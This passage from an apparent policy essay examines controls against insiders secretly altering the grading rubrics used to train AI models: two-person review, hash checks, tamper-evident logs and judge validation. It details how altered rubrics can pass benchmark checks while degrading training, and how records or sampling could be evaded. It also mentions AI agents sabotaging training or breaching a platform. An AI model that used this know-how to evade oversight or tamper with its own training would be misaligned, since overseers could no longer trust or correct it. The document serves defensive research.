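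Two-person approval constrains those 12. When an editor proposes a change, the software shows the old and new wording side by side to a second person, who accepts or rejects it. Training uses the new text only after it is accepted, and any further edit cancels the acceptance. Administrators must follow the same rule, or someone could bypass the review, as happened at xAI. A lone saboteur then has to show the text to a colleague, and someone with one stolen password needs a second. An AI agent can propose a change but cannot put it into effect.

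Two colluding employees can defeat this control, and so can one inattentive reviewer. Anthropic had the second problem with its training environments, the packages of tasks and scoring rules in which a model practises. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those reviewers had a specific warning, and a reviewer who receives a routine wording change without one will probably do worse. The approver then knows that the change took effect but not what it does, so its effect stays hidden.

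A company can also separate duties, so that people who write rubrics cannot start production runs and people who start runs cannot edit rubrics. The writer submits a version for approval, and a different employee selects the approved version and launches the job. An engineer under pressure to rescue a disappointing run then cannot loosen its criteria, and neither can an AI agent that has permission to restart a stalled run but not to edit the rubric. But separation does not stop a harmful criterion that has passed review, because the second employee launches the run in good faith. It is also difficult for small teams, where the same three or four people write the criteria, start the runs and read the results. Giving one AI agent permission to do both jobs removes the separation, perhaps without the company noticing.

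A second approver is useful only if that person understands the text. Named ownership assigns each grading file to particular people, and the software automatically sends them every proposed change. The owner of a medical rubric might be a physician, while the shared template might belong to whoever is responsible for the whole training run. Anthropic already has owners for its training environments, and in spring 2026 it asked them to test and fix what they had built.

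Requiring approval from a file's owner prevents an author from choosing a friendly or busy colleague as the approver. It also ensures that careless deletions are reviewed by someone who knows why the line was there. But a malicious owner is in a stronger position than an ordinary employee, so every file needs at least two owners, none of whom can approve their own edits. The list of owners needs the same protection as the rubrics, since anyone who can edit it can make themselves an owner.

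The fifth control checks the instructions when a run begins. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing a single comma produces a different one. When the owners approve a set of instructions, the system adds its hash to a list. Before a run starts, the launcher hashes the exact text that the judge model will receive, and starts the run only if that hash is on the list. If the run reloads its instructions partway through, the launcher repeats the check. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar technique, checksums, to reveal whether someone has swapped approved model weights for others. Anthropic's 2024 plans applied the same idea to employees' computers, allowing only approved software to run on them.

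A launcher like this blocks unreviewed text regardless of who wrote it or why. It would have stopped both Grok edits if xAI had used one for system prompts and nobody could have switched it off. It can still let someone use an old rubric by accident, because the hash of a rubric approved last month stays valid unless each approval expires or applies only to a named run. The launcher also cannot assess meaning, so it will start a run with a harmful instruction if reviewers approved it. The engineers who maintain the launcher and the list could disable the check, so changes to either also need a second person's approval.

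### Executives and emergencies

These controls don't bind a chief executive who can order an administrator to turn them off, but they make it harder for the executive to act alone. The executive needs the administrator to carry out the order, and the administrator can refuse, object or later describe what happened. This protection weakens if the company gives the administrator's job to an AI agent that obeys senior staff.

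A company can go further by requiring more than one person to approve an override. Anthropic's policy once had a similar rule for another purpose. The May 2025 version allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, to jointly approve interim safeguards when the required ones were not ready. They had to share the plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Applied to grading instructions, such a rule would require two officers to agree to any override and to tell the board. Although the board could not reverse the training, it could withhold the model from release.

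Overrides also exist for good reasons. A run on thousands of chips may start rewarding nonsense at night, when no owner is awake to approve a correction. Most such emergencies only require someone to stop the run or restore an instruction that reviewers have already approved. A company can let one person do either alone, because neither introduces new text.

If new text cannot wait, the override can expire after a few hours and alert people outside the user's chain of command. The system can also mark the resulting checkpoints so that nobody can release them before a review. Without such limits, the override permanently exempts whoever holds it and anyone who steals that person's account.

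### Too many rubrics to read

Review takes time, and a company may have far more grading text than its staff can read. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment, about 20,000 prompts had 7 to 20 model-written criteria each, or 140,000 to 400,000 in total. At one minute per criterion, one reviewer would need about 2,300 to 6,700 hours to read them once, or roughly one to four working years. A frontier developer probably has many more criteria, some from outside vendors whose staff it has never vetted. Researchers also edit instructions as experiments, which may not be worth running if they have to wait two days for approval.

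Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this objection. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated review covered every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning because of misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time. The company tries to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

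In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, set a specification that rewards and environments had to meet, and required staff to recertify each repaired environment before another run could use it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring rules a model could cheat. Nothing suggests these defects were sabotage, but if so many honest errors reached production, a deliberate one could too.

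The freeze also counts against the objection. A leading developer decided it could go a month without any changes to its production environments, so the pace of research does not rule out a review that takes a day or two.

Tiered review deals with much of the remaining difficulty. In the research tier, staff edit instructions freely, but the software labels every resulting checkpoint as experimental and blocks anyone from releasing it, using it as a judge model or continuing a production run from it. In the production tier, the access controls apply in full, and the level of review varies. Two people read the shared template, the prompt that generates rubrics and any common set of weights word by word, because these are short and affect a large share of the rewards. Individual rubrics get automated checks, and reviewers read a random sample. A vendor's rubrics enter as a fixed batch with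 its own hash, so that nobody can alter them after the sample is drawn.

The size of the sample determines what it can catch. If someone has altered a fraction f of the rubrics and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered rubric is about:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a reviewer samples 300 rubrics and 1% of the total have been altered, the chance that the sample contains no altered rubrics is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 0.1% have been altered, the chance rises to about 74%. The reviewer also has to recognise an altered rubric, so the chance of a miss is higher in both cases. Sampling therefore protects reasonably well against widespread changes to individual rubrics, but poorly against changes to a few.

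This scheme depends on keeping research separate from production. ByteDance emphasised that the alleged tampering stayed inside a research project, and if so, the two did stay separate. The harder case is an experimental rubric that moves into production because it produced good results. Reviewers have to read it as if it were new, even though the team may by then consider it proven.

### What laboratories and rules ask for

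None of the main public frameworks requires two people to approve a change to grading instructions. They mostly address the theft of model weights, and only some of their provisions extend to training.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to cover the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain this knowledge. Insider-threat programmes, formal data classification and divided networks first appear at the third of their five levels, which they think companies can probably start working on now. Reaching the two highest levels would change how a company works and might require government help.

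Both RAND frameworks concern confidentiality, and measures that protect secrets can make integrity harder to protect. The central principle for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, which means reducing the number of people who know a whole technique. If a company treats its rubrics as secret know-how, fewer employees will be able to read them and fewer will be qualified to notice a bad edit. A company that follows this advice needs at least two people in each compartment who understand the grading files.

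The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitments focus on unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, but it also treats insiders as a separate threat. Its measures against them include checking training data for signs of tampering. This check might still miss an altered grading instruction, because the change leaves no falsified labels to find.

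California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, including by people inside the company, so the law covers more than theft. It is less clear whether it covers changes to grading instructions, because the company would have authorised the training run that changed the weights, but not the altered instructions used to assign rewards. The law also lets the company choose its own controls. Unauthorised modification of weights is one category of reportable safety incident, but only when it results in death or injury, which a quiet shift in a model's values would rarely cause.

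Anthropic has changed its public position on insiders more than once. Its October 2024 plans included mandatory code review and approval by several people, mainly to keep any one employee from having permanent access to model weights. On May 14, 2025, the company amended its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the amendment extended that exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

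"Sophisticated" here describes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. An employee who launches training runs almost certainly qualifies. A rubric writer with no such access remained within the standard's scope, but the standard concerned attempts to steal weights, not changes to rubrics. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not say how many employees it affected.

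About a week later the company activated the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls focused on model weights, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights. They also include stricter procedures for managing changes, which could protect training files if the company applies them there.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, covers much more than theft. One requirement for developers, once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, is a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use that access to cause catastrophic harm, including by modifying models without authorisation. According to the policy, this will probably require internal controls that restrict every employee, including the chief executive. None of the other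 frameworks discussed here addresses executives so directly.

However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. It also concerns catastrophic harm, which would exclude many shifts in values. The recommendation is no longer about a distant future, because in an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

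Anthropic's goals are more modest. In its October 2026 roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated purpose is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models. A second goal, for July 2027, is to harden internal systems against attempts to compromise weights or training. Searching the records would help the company discover an unapproved edit, but only the hardening might prevent one. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had measures to limit most kinds of intentional sabotage of training but could not definitively rule out such sabotage.

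## Whether the change would show up in the records

Software that stores shared code keeps a history of every edit, so a change to the rubric will usually leave a trace. But the judge model reads a filled-in template, and an error or edit in the template, or in the software that fills it in, can change the rewards without appearing in the rubric's history. The second premise therefore depends on what the company records, who keeps the records, and whether anyone compares them with what the reviewers approved.

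### What a useful record holds

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full text the judge model received, after software filled in the template | The stored rubric can differ from the text that produced the rewards |
| The judge model's version and settings | The same text can produce different scores under another model or another setting |
| The author and approver of the instructions | These tie the edit to particular accounts, including an AI agent's and that of the employee who assigned its task |
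| The training run and the step within it | These show which checkpoints the edit affected and how far back the developer must go |
| The answers and their scores | Someone can score the same answers again under the approved text |

The settings include how much randomness the judge model uses and the formula that turns its verdicts into a reward. The judge's version is harder to identify when the model in training acts as its own judge, as at DeepSeek. That judge changes with every update, so the record has to show which checkpoint gave each score.

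Banerjee and Aarne warn that keeping a complete history of a model would probably create major storage bottlenecks, because it could mean saving the weights, the data batch and much else at every training step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes per step. Grading records are far smaller. One pass through the prompts in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment would produce about 320,000 gradings, which would take up about 2.6 gigabytes at 8 kilobytes of text each. A run a thousand times larger would need 2.6 terabytes, slightly more than one copy of those weights.

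Grading instructions are also easier to check than weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable hash to compare them with. Grading instructions usually stay the same for a whole run. Some methods rewrite their rubrics during training, and a developer using one has to log every version.

### One altered word

The launcher described earlier compares hashes before a run starts. Hashes also make the records hard to falsify afterwards, as a toy version can show. Each letter is given its place in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26), and the hash is the sum of the letters. The approved criterion "The answer must name the interaction" comes to 380. If the judge model received "may" (39) in place of "must" (73), the executed text would come to 346. An investigator who found 380 in the approval record and 346 in the run record would know that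 the judge model did not receive the text the reviewers approved.

This toy hash doesn't detect a change that only reorders the words, because the sum stays the same. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

The records themselves also need protection, or someone could change the approval entry to 346 and make the two match. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. For stored training data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest hardware that can be written only once, along with periodic re-hashing to check that nothing has changed. A hash chain makes tampering visible even if someone gets past the hardware. The code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

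chain code = H(previous chain code, new entry)

In a toy chain, H could multiply the previous code by 3, add the new entry's value, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its chain code is its own value.

| Entry | Original value | Original chain code | Value after tampering | Chain code after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions approved | 380 | 380 | 346 | 346 |
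| Run launched | 215 | 355 | 215 | 253 |
| Checkpoint saved | 402 | 467 | 402 | 161 |

Changing the approval entry changes every later code. Anyone who wrote down the code 467 before the tampering can see that the history has changed. But whoever controls the whole log can recompute the chain in moments, so the chain protects the company only if someone outside that person's control holds a copy of the latest code.

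### Signed build records

Software companies similarly need to know that the program they ship came from the source code they reviewed. Two open standards address this problem. Under one of them, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the system that builds a program also produces a provenance record, which identifies the resulting file by its hash and lists the source code, settings and build system used to make it. The build system signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the record unaltered. SLSA's highest build level also requires the system to keep its signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps.

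The other standard, in-toto, covers a whole sequence of steps. A project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may carry it out. Each step produces a signed record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a verifier checks that the hashes match from one step to the next. If in-toto were applied to training, the checkpoint would take the place of the finished program. The approval step would output 380 but the judging step would take in 346, so verification would fail.

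Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend keeping signed records of the data sources, training settings and evaluation results behind each checkpoint. They do not mention grading instructions, but a developer could add them to these records with little extra work.

Software engineers can often rebuild a program from the same source and check that the result is identical, but repeating a training run usually gives slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Without that independent check, a signed training record is only as trustworthy as the launcher that signs it.

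### What a complete record leaves out

A complete log shows that "must" became "may", but a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the edit trains the model to overlook drug interactions or corrects a criterion that marked down good answers to simple questions. The effect depends on how the judge model applies the new word to thousands of answers.

If a reviewer approved the edit without understanding it, every hash matches and every signature is valid. The record becomes useful only once someone finds a problem in the finished model, when investigators can use it to identify the edit, the people who wrote and approved it, and the checkpoints it affected. By then the model has already changed, though the prospect of being identified may deter an employee who expects the company to look.

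The insider may also be the person who keeps the log. A hash chain can expose changes made to an entry after it was written, but not an entry that was false from the start or one that an administrator kept from being recorded.

One remedy is to have another team keep the log. The launcher sends its records directly to that team, and nobody who writes rubrics or runs training can edit them. To falsify the log, an insider then needs an accomplice on that team or control of the launcher. The company can also give the latest chain code to its board or an outside auditor. This protects the log's integrity and keeps the rubrics confidential, because the code reveals nothing useful about them. These measures do little against a chief executive who controls both teams from the start and can decide what enters the log.

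The company can learn what an edit does by scoring a fixed set of answers again after every change. Suppose the set has 500 pairs. The judge model's verdicts vary a little by chance, so the team runs the old instructions twice and finds that 10 verdicts differ. If the new instructions change 60 verdicts, the edit has clearly had an effect, and a reviewer can read those 60 pairs to see which answers it favours. If they change 12, the edit has had no visible effect on that set. The team should also compare the new instructions with a much older approved version, because a series of small edits can add up to a large one.

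Re-scoring resembles the canary tests that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for data filters, but it compares two versions of the instructions and does not need known bad samples. The approver learns more from it than from a line of changed text. It still misses an edit that matters only for subjects outside the set of answers. The people who write rubrics should not choose those answers.

### What Anthropic does

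As of October 2026, Anthropic was still working towards its goal of having central, AI-searched records by January 2027, which it calls "eyes on everything". It does not specify whether the "critical" work it plans to record includes edits to grading instructions, but recording them would clearly serve the goal's purpose of detecting manipulated training.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, the company already had automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, its coding agent, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The report presents these as safeguards against sabotage by AI models, but monitoring pull requests could also help with a human insider if the company stores its rubrics the way it stores code.

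Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Every full-time employee receives the complete version, which helps staff hold the company to its plans but also gives a malicious employee the removed details.

Anthropic has also begun signing all its internal token traffic. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) The signing grew out of a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. Anthropic said its original concern was that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after its training. So far the signing has caught one glitch, which the company calls extremely rare and benign. That suggests the system can detect small faults, but one accident is little evidence of how well it would detect someone trying to evade it.

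Signatures could show that a verdict came from the approved judge model and that nobody altered it on the way to the training algorithm. They would not by themselves expose a change to the instructions, because a judge model given altered instructions still produces verdicts with valid signatures. To expose the change, the signed record would also have to contain the instructions or their hash, and someone would have to check that these match the approved version.

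### The check that Anthropic stopped running

Anthropic's former comparison of its post-training data and rewards with its constitution came closer to testing what instructions mean. Anthropic was looking for "egregious inconsistencies" that Claude could detect, and planned to extend the work to other models in high-stakes use, including internal models used for evaluation. Instead, it retired the goal in its current form on October 19, 2026. The comparison had found nothing new, and a recent repeat on a sample of training data had also flagged nothing.

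This may have been a sensible decision. Staff time is limited, and Anthropic's review of its training environments that spring had already found many problems. If two independent reviews keep finding the same problems, few others probably remain. The company also still tests finished models against the constitution, and says it will publish more about its thinking.

Quiet, deliberate edits are rare, so a check for them will find nothing most of the time even if it works perfectly. The reviews that made this check seem redundant may also depend on the same staff, guidelines or models, and so could share its blind spots. A separate look at the rewards might have caught an insider who had got around one of those reviews.

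How reassuring the result is depends on the kind of edit. As with reviewing rubrics, a clean sample of 1,000 would suggest, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of items contain violations that the reviewer can recognise. Anthropic has not published its sample size. An edit to a shared template would affect nearly every reward, so even a small sample would include it. Detection would then depend on whether Claude recognised the problem, and the process looked only for egregious ones.

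Anthropic could have measured this by planting rewards that violated the constitution and counting how many the process caught, but its account of the decision mentions no such test. Without one, a null result could mean either that the data were clean or that the check was insensitive. The decision seems reasonable as a way to save effort on ordinary errors, but the null result is weak evidence that nobody had made a mild edit on purpose. Running the check occasionally, at times staff cannot predict, would preserve some of its value with less effort.

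### Monitoring and dissent

Intensive monitoring could discourage the employees who are most likely to report a bad edit. A researcher who suspects a problem with a rubric may have to open files outside their usual work, question colleagues and consult an outside expert. Software that looks for insider threats could flag any of these actions.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why employees might worry. In October 2026, the company said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI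 employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo with NPR denying that the company dismisses employees for raising concerns.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

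The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a very different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They say they acted within the norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

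Wang's explanation shows how an access record can mislead. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes. A log would show only that an employee had opened an executive's email. The public evidence does not settle which side is right about any of the three, and OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings.

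Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI on October 29 to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. According to Constantin, their letter also says that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly. OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay of a known incident is an easier test than a live one, but the result suggests that automated monitoring can catch things that managers miss or ignore.

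The objection is much stronger against monitoring people's conversations than against logging changes to grading instructions. A company can record who edited and approved each rubric, and what text the judge model read, without looking at anyone's phone or private messages. It can let staff read the log without flagging them as suspicious for doing so, and require approval from someone outside the employee's chain of command before searching personal communications. Anthropic's planned search for "concerning behavior" is broader, so its effect on dissent will depend on what the company counts as concerning and who reviews the results. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear written rules on working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help at any company that monitors its staff closely.

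### Confidential reports to regulators

A regulator could check a company's controls without revealing those controls to potential attackers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on insider threats in a confidential annex, separate from what they publish about misbehaviour by AI models. Public details could help a malicious insider plan around the safeguards.

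The annex would cover an insider's means, motive and opportunity. For motive, a company would describe its background checks, list security violations and, where employment and privacy law allows, say how many people it had flagged. For opportunity, it would report how many people have each level of access to its models, what it logs, and which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. It would also say whether employees can confidentially report suspected attempts to recruit or coerce them.

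Delaney and colleagues base the proposal on existing law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, nearly identical in text, require developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's code calls for a description of all security measures. These rules give companies considerable freedom over what to include, and much of the proposed annex goes beyond current practice.

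Some indicators are hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. However, a company could have a low number because it doesn't look carefully, or a high one because it flags people who disagree with management. A regulator would need to know the company's reasons for flagging people and have enough expertise to judge those reasons.

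The proposal also covers grading instructions only partly. It notes that a rogue employee or model could corrupt the AI-based evaluators used in training, but its access counts cover only who can use, fine-tune or copy internal models. A company could complete the annex without saying how many people can edit a rubric. Regulators could ask for that number, along with the share of production runs whose executed instructions matched the approved hash. They could also collect the latest chain code with each report, so that not even a chief executive could rewrite the earlier log unnoticed.

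## Whether altered instructions can pass the checks on the judge

To validate a judge model, developers usually have people label a sample of answers and have the model score the same answers under its instructions. They accept the model and instructions together if the two sets of verdicts agree often enough. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge matched the human verdict on 92.67% of them.

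Agreement is lower on questions of taste because people also disagree with each other. For *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), three annotators judged 60 items in each of two domains. On engineering questions, the judge agreed with the annotators 62% to 78% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69.3% of the time on average. By that standard, the judge did about as well as another person. But an agreement rate of 70% on 60 items has a margin of error of about 12 points, so an edit that lowered the judge's agreement by ten points could easily pass this kind of check.

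### What an average leaves out

Such a check covers only the kinds of answers in the sample. If the sample consists of general questions and the training run also includes legal advice, the developer is assuming that good agreement on general questions carries over to legal advice. It may not, because a judge's reliability can vary between domains, according to the same study of preference tuning.

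Adding a few legal questions to the sample helps very little. If they make up 2% of a benchmark, a ten-point fall in agreement on them lowers the total by 0.2 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 comparisons, that is two more wrong verdicts, while the margin of error on the total is nearly three points.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when most of the sample deserves the same verdict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judge models grade reports on security flaws in simulated cloud systems. One rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports but rejected 98.6% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of the reports were flawed, but 52%, close to chance, on a balanced set. Developers often build test sets by planting defects, so an edit that made a judge reject almost everything could look harmless. Reporting accuracy separately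 for correct and flawed work avoids this problem.

### Preference drift

Ding and colleagues, whose experiments changed only the rubric, studied the gap between the answers a developer checks and the answers it trains on. They call the first set the benchmark and the second the target. Rubric-induced preference drift occurs when a change of rubric meets two conditions:

benchmark agreement (new rubric) ≥ benchmark agreement (old rubric) − ε

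target agreement (new rubric) < target agreement (old rubric) − τ

Agreement is the share of verdicts that match a fixed reference, here human preference labels. The tolerance ε is the small drop in agreement a developer would overlook, and τ is the smallest drop on the target that counts as drift. The first condition means the new rubric passes the usual check, and the second means it has made the judge worse where the developer will use it.

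The main experiments used four pairs of datasets, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. The judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, set to answer without randomness. The researchers measured agreement on 1,000 comparisons per domain that had not been used to choose the rubrics.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark agreement, old → new | Target agreement, old → new | Fall on target |
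|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, real-world questions | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | 9.5 points |
| UltraFeedback, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | 4.6 points |
| SafeRLHF, RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | 27.9 points |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data, SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | 7.1 points |

Each comparison has two possible verdicts, so random guessing would score about 0.5. In the third row, the judge's agreement with people fell from more than 0.8 to just above 0.5. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that the edit was an improvement.

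The 27.9-point fall is the study's headline number, but it is far from typical. Three further pairings produced falls of 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points, which makes the median of all seven 4.6 points. The smallest came from the same two datasets as the largest, with their roles reversed. How much damage an edit can hide therefore seems to depend heavily on which answers the developer happens to check. (*When Rubrics Backfire*, a conference listing that also reports the 27.9% figure, describes the same study under another title, so it is not a second confirmation.)

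Replacing the judge model did not undo the drift. When Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 used the altered rubric from the largest case, target agreement fell by 21.7 and 18.8 points respectively, while benchmark agreement rose for both. Ding and colleagues describe the harmlessness results from a second round, with Gemma-3-12B as the original judge, as weaker and mixed because the gap between benchmark and target agreement sometimes narrowed. That measure understates the problem, since in one case the gap narrowed because target agreement started far above benchmark agreement and fell by 21 points to near its level. Target agreement fell in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset pair, by between 1.1 and 21 points.

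Asgari and colleagues found more directly that the grading criteria affect the result more than the choice of judge does. They gave three Claude models the same reports and two sets of criteria. Under criteria written by hand, the judges passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports. Under criteria written by a model, they passed 0% to 4.2%, mostly because those criteria required things the task did not, such as advice on fixing the flaws. Switching between judges changed the result by only a few percentage points.

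A second reader might not notice anything wrong with an altered rubric either. Ding and colleagues had a separate language model compare each altered rubric with the original 30 times, without telling it which was which. The model preferred the altered version every time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because on the helpfulness tasks the model also preferred every rewrite made without feedback on performance, so it may favor rewritten rubrics in general. No human reviewers took part, but a company that used a language model to approve changes to its rubrics would have approved these.

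Judges do not always follow their rubrics, which is the main reason to doubt that a small edit would work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. A judge that followed its instructions would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in the other. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected them by hand. If the result is right, many edits would have little effect on a judge like this one. That is poor protection, because the judge would ignore the approved instructions just as often, and a developer that made it follow instructions better would also make harmful edits more effective.

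The drift experiments have other limits. All the judges are open models, most of them small by current standards. The editor had labelled examples from the target domain, which an outsider might lack but an employee who works with preference data would probably have. Most importantly, the altered rubrics only lowered agreement with human labels, which any error would do. An insider who wants a model to favour one political party needs the judge to make particular errors in a consistent direction. That could be harder to achieve, but it could also be easier to hide if the benchmark contains hardly any political questions.

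### How much drift happens by accident

Some drift would occur even without an attacker, because any rewrite of a rubric can change verdicts in places nobody checks. Ding and colleagues made some rewrites without performance feedback, which give a rough idea of the size of this drift. With these rewrites, Qwen3-14B's target agreement fell by 4.7 points on real-world questions, 2.9 on creative writing, and 2.4 and 2.1 on the two harmlessness pairs. These figures are closer to the maximum than the average, because the researchers reported the acceptable rewrites that did worst on the target.

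Undirected rewriting could therefore account for more than half of the 4.6-point fall on creative writing and about half of the 9.5-point fall on real-world questions. It accounts for very little of the 27.9-point fall. Deliberate alteration clearly adds to the fall, but typically by only a few points.

Well-meant revision can do much more damage than this when nobody compares the result with human labels. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models review rubrics for gaps and ambiguity, a common way to improve them. A hand-written rubric passed 97% of correct reports at first and 6% after repeated self-review. The reviewing model kept adding requirements and deleted useful criteria as vague. An investigator therefore cannot infer sabotage just because a rubric has drifted, and a saboteur can plausibly blame well-meant revision. A company needs a check that detects changed verdicts whatever the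 editor intended.

### Models trained on the altered verdicts

Ding and colleagues also trained models on the judge's verdicts. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 pairs of answers per domain, once under the original rubric and once under the altered one. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train one copy of a small model on each set of labels. Both copies then answered 1,000 new prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer to each. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the copy trained under the altered rubric, for Llama models with about 8 billion parameters. If the edit had made no difference, the share would be near 50%.

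| Pairs used for training | Prompts used for testing | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is about three points, so chance does not explain any of these results. DeepSeek-V3 had other roles in the study, but separate reward models also tended to favour the copies trained under the original rubric. The Llama copies trained under the altered rubric were generally no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

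The second row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a benchmark. Its models trained only on benchmark pairs, where the judge's agreement with people had risen slightly, yet they still came out worse on benchmark prompts. Ding and colleagues explain that the check uses a fixed set of answers, while training changes the answers a model writes. Even on fixed answers, a change to the rubric can alter many labels without changing the agreement score. Two rubrics that each match the human label 70% of the time could disagree with each other on as many as 60% of comparisons, if they are never wrong on the same one. The two sets of labels would then train quite different models, even though the developer would see the same score for both.

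Similar results come from judges that nobody tampered with. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three standard benchmarks differed by less than one point. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier findings that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by the makers of one of the benchmarks, calls a good score a prerequisite for strong training but not sufficient.

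The win rates show that an altered rubric can make a small model worse, as judged by a third model, but they do not show that it gave the model new values. Two examples from the study suggest what changed. One trained model answered a yes-or-no question with a single word where the other added an explanation, and another declined a harmless question about what people find attractive. Reluctance to discuss harmless subjects is closer to a change in values than brevity is, but the researchers did not test whether either habit survived further training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, the survey of rubric research, describes an altered rubric as "a permanent bias injection mechanism", but the experiments do not show that the effect is permanent.

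### Examples, voting and a second benchmark

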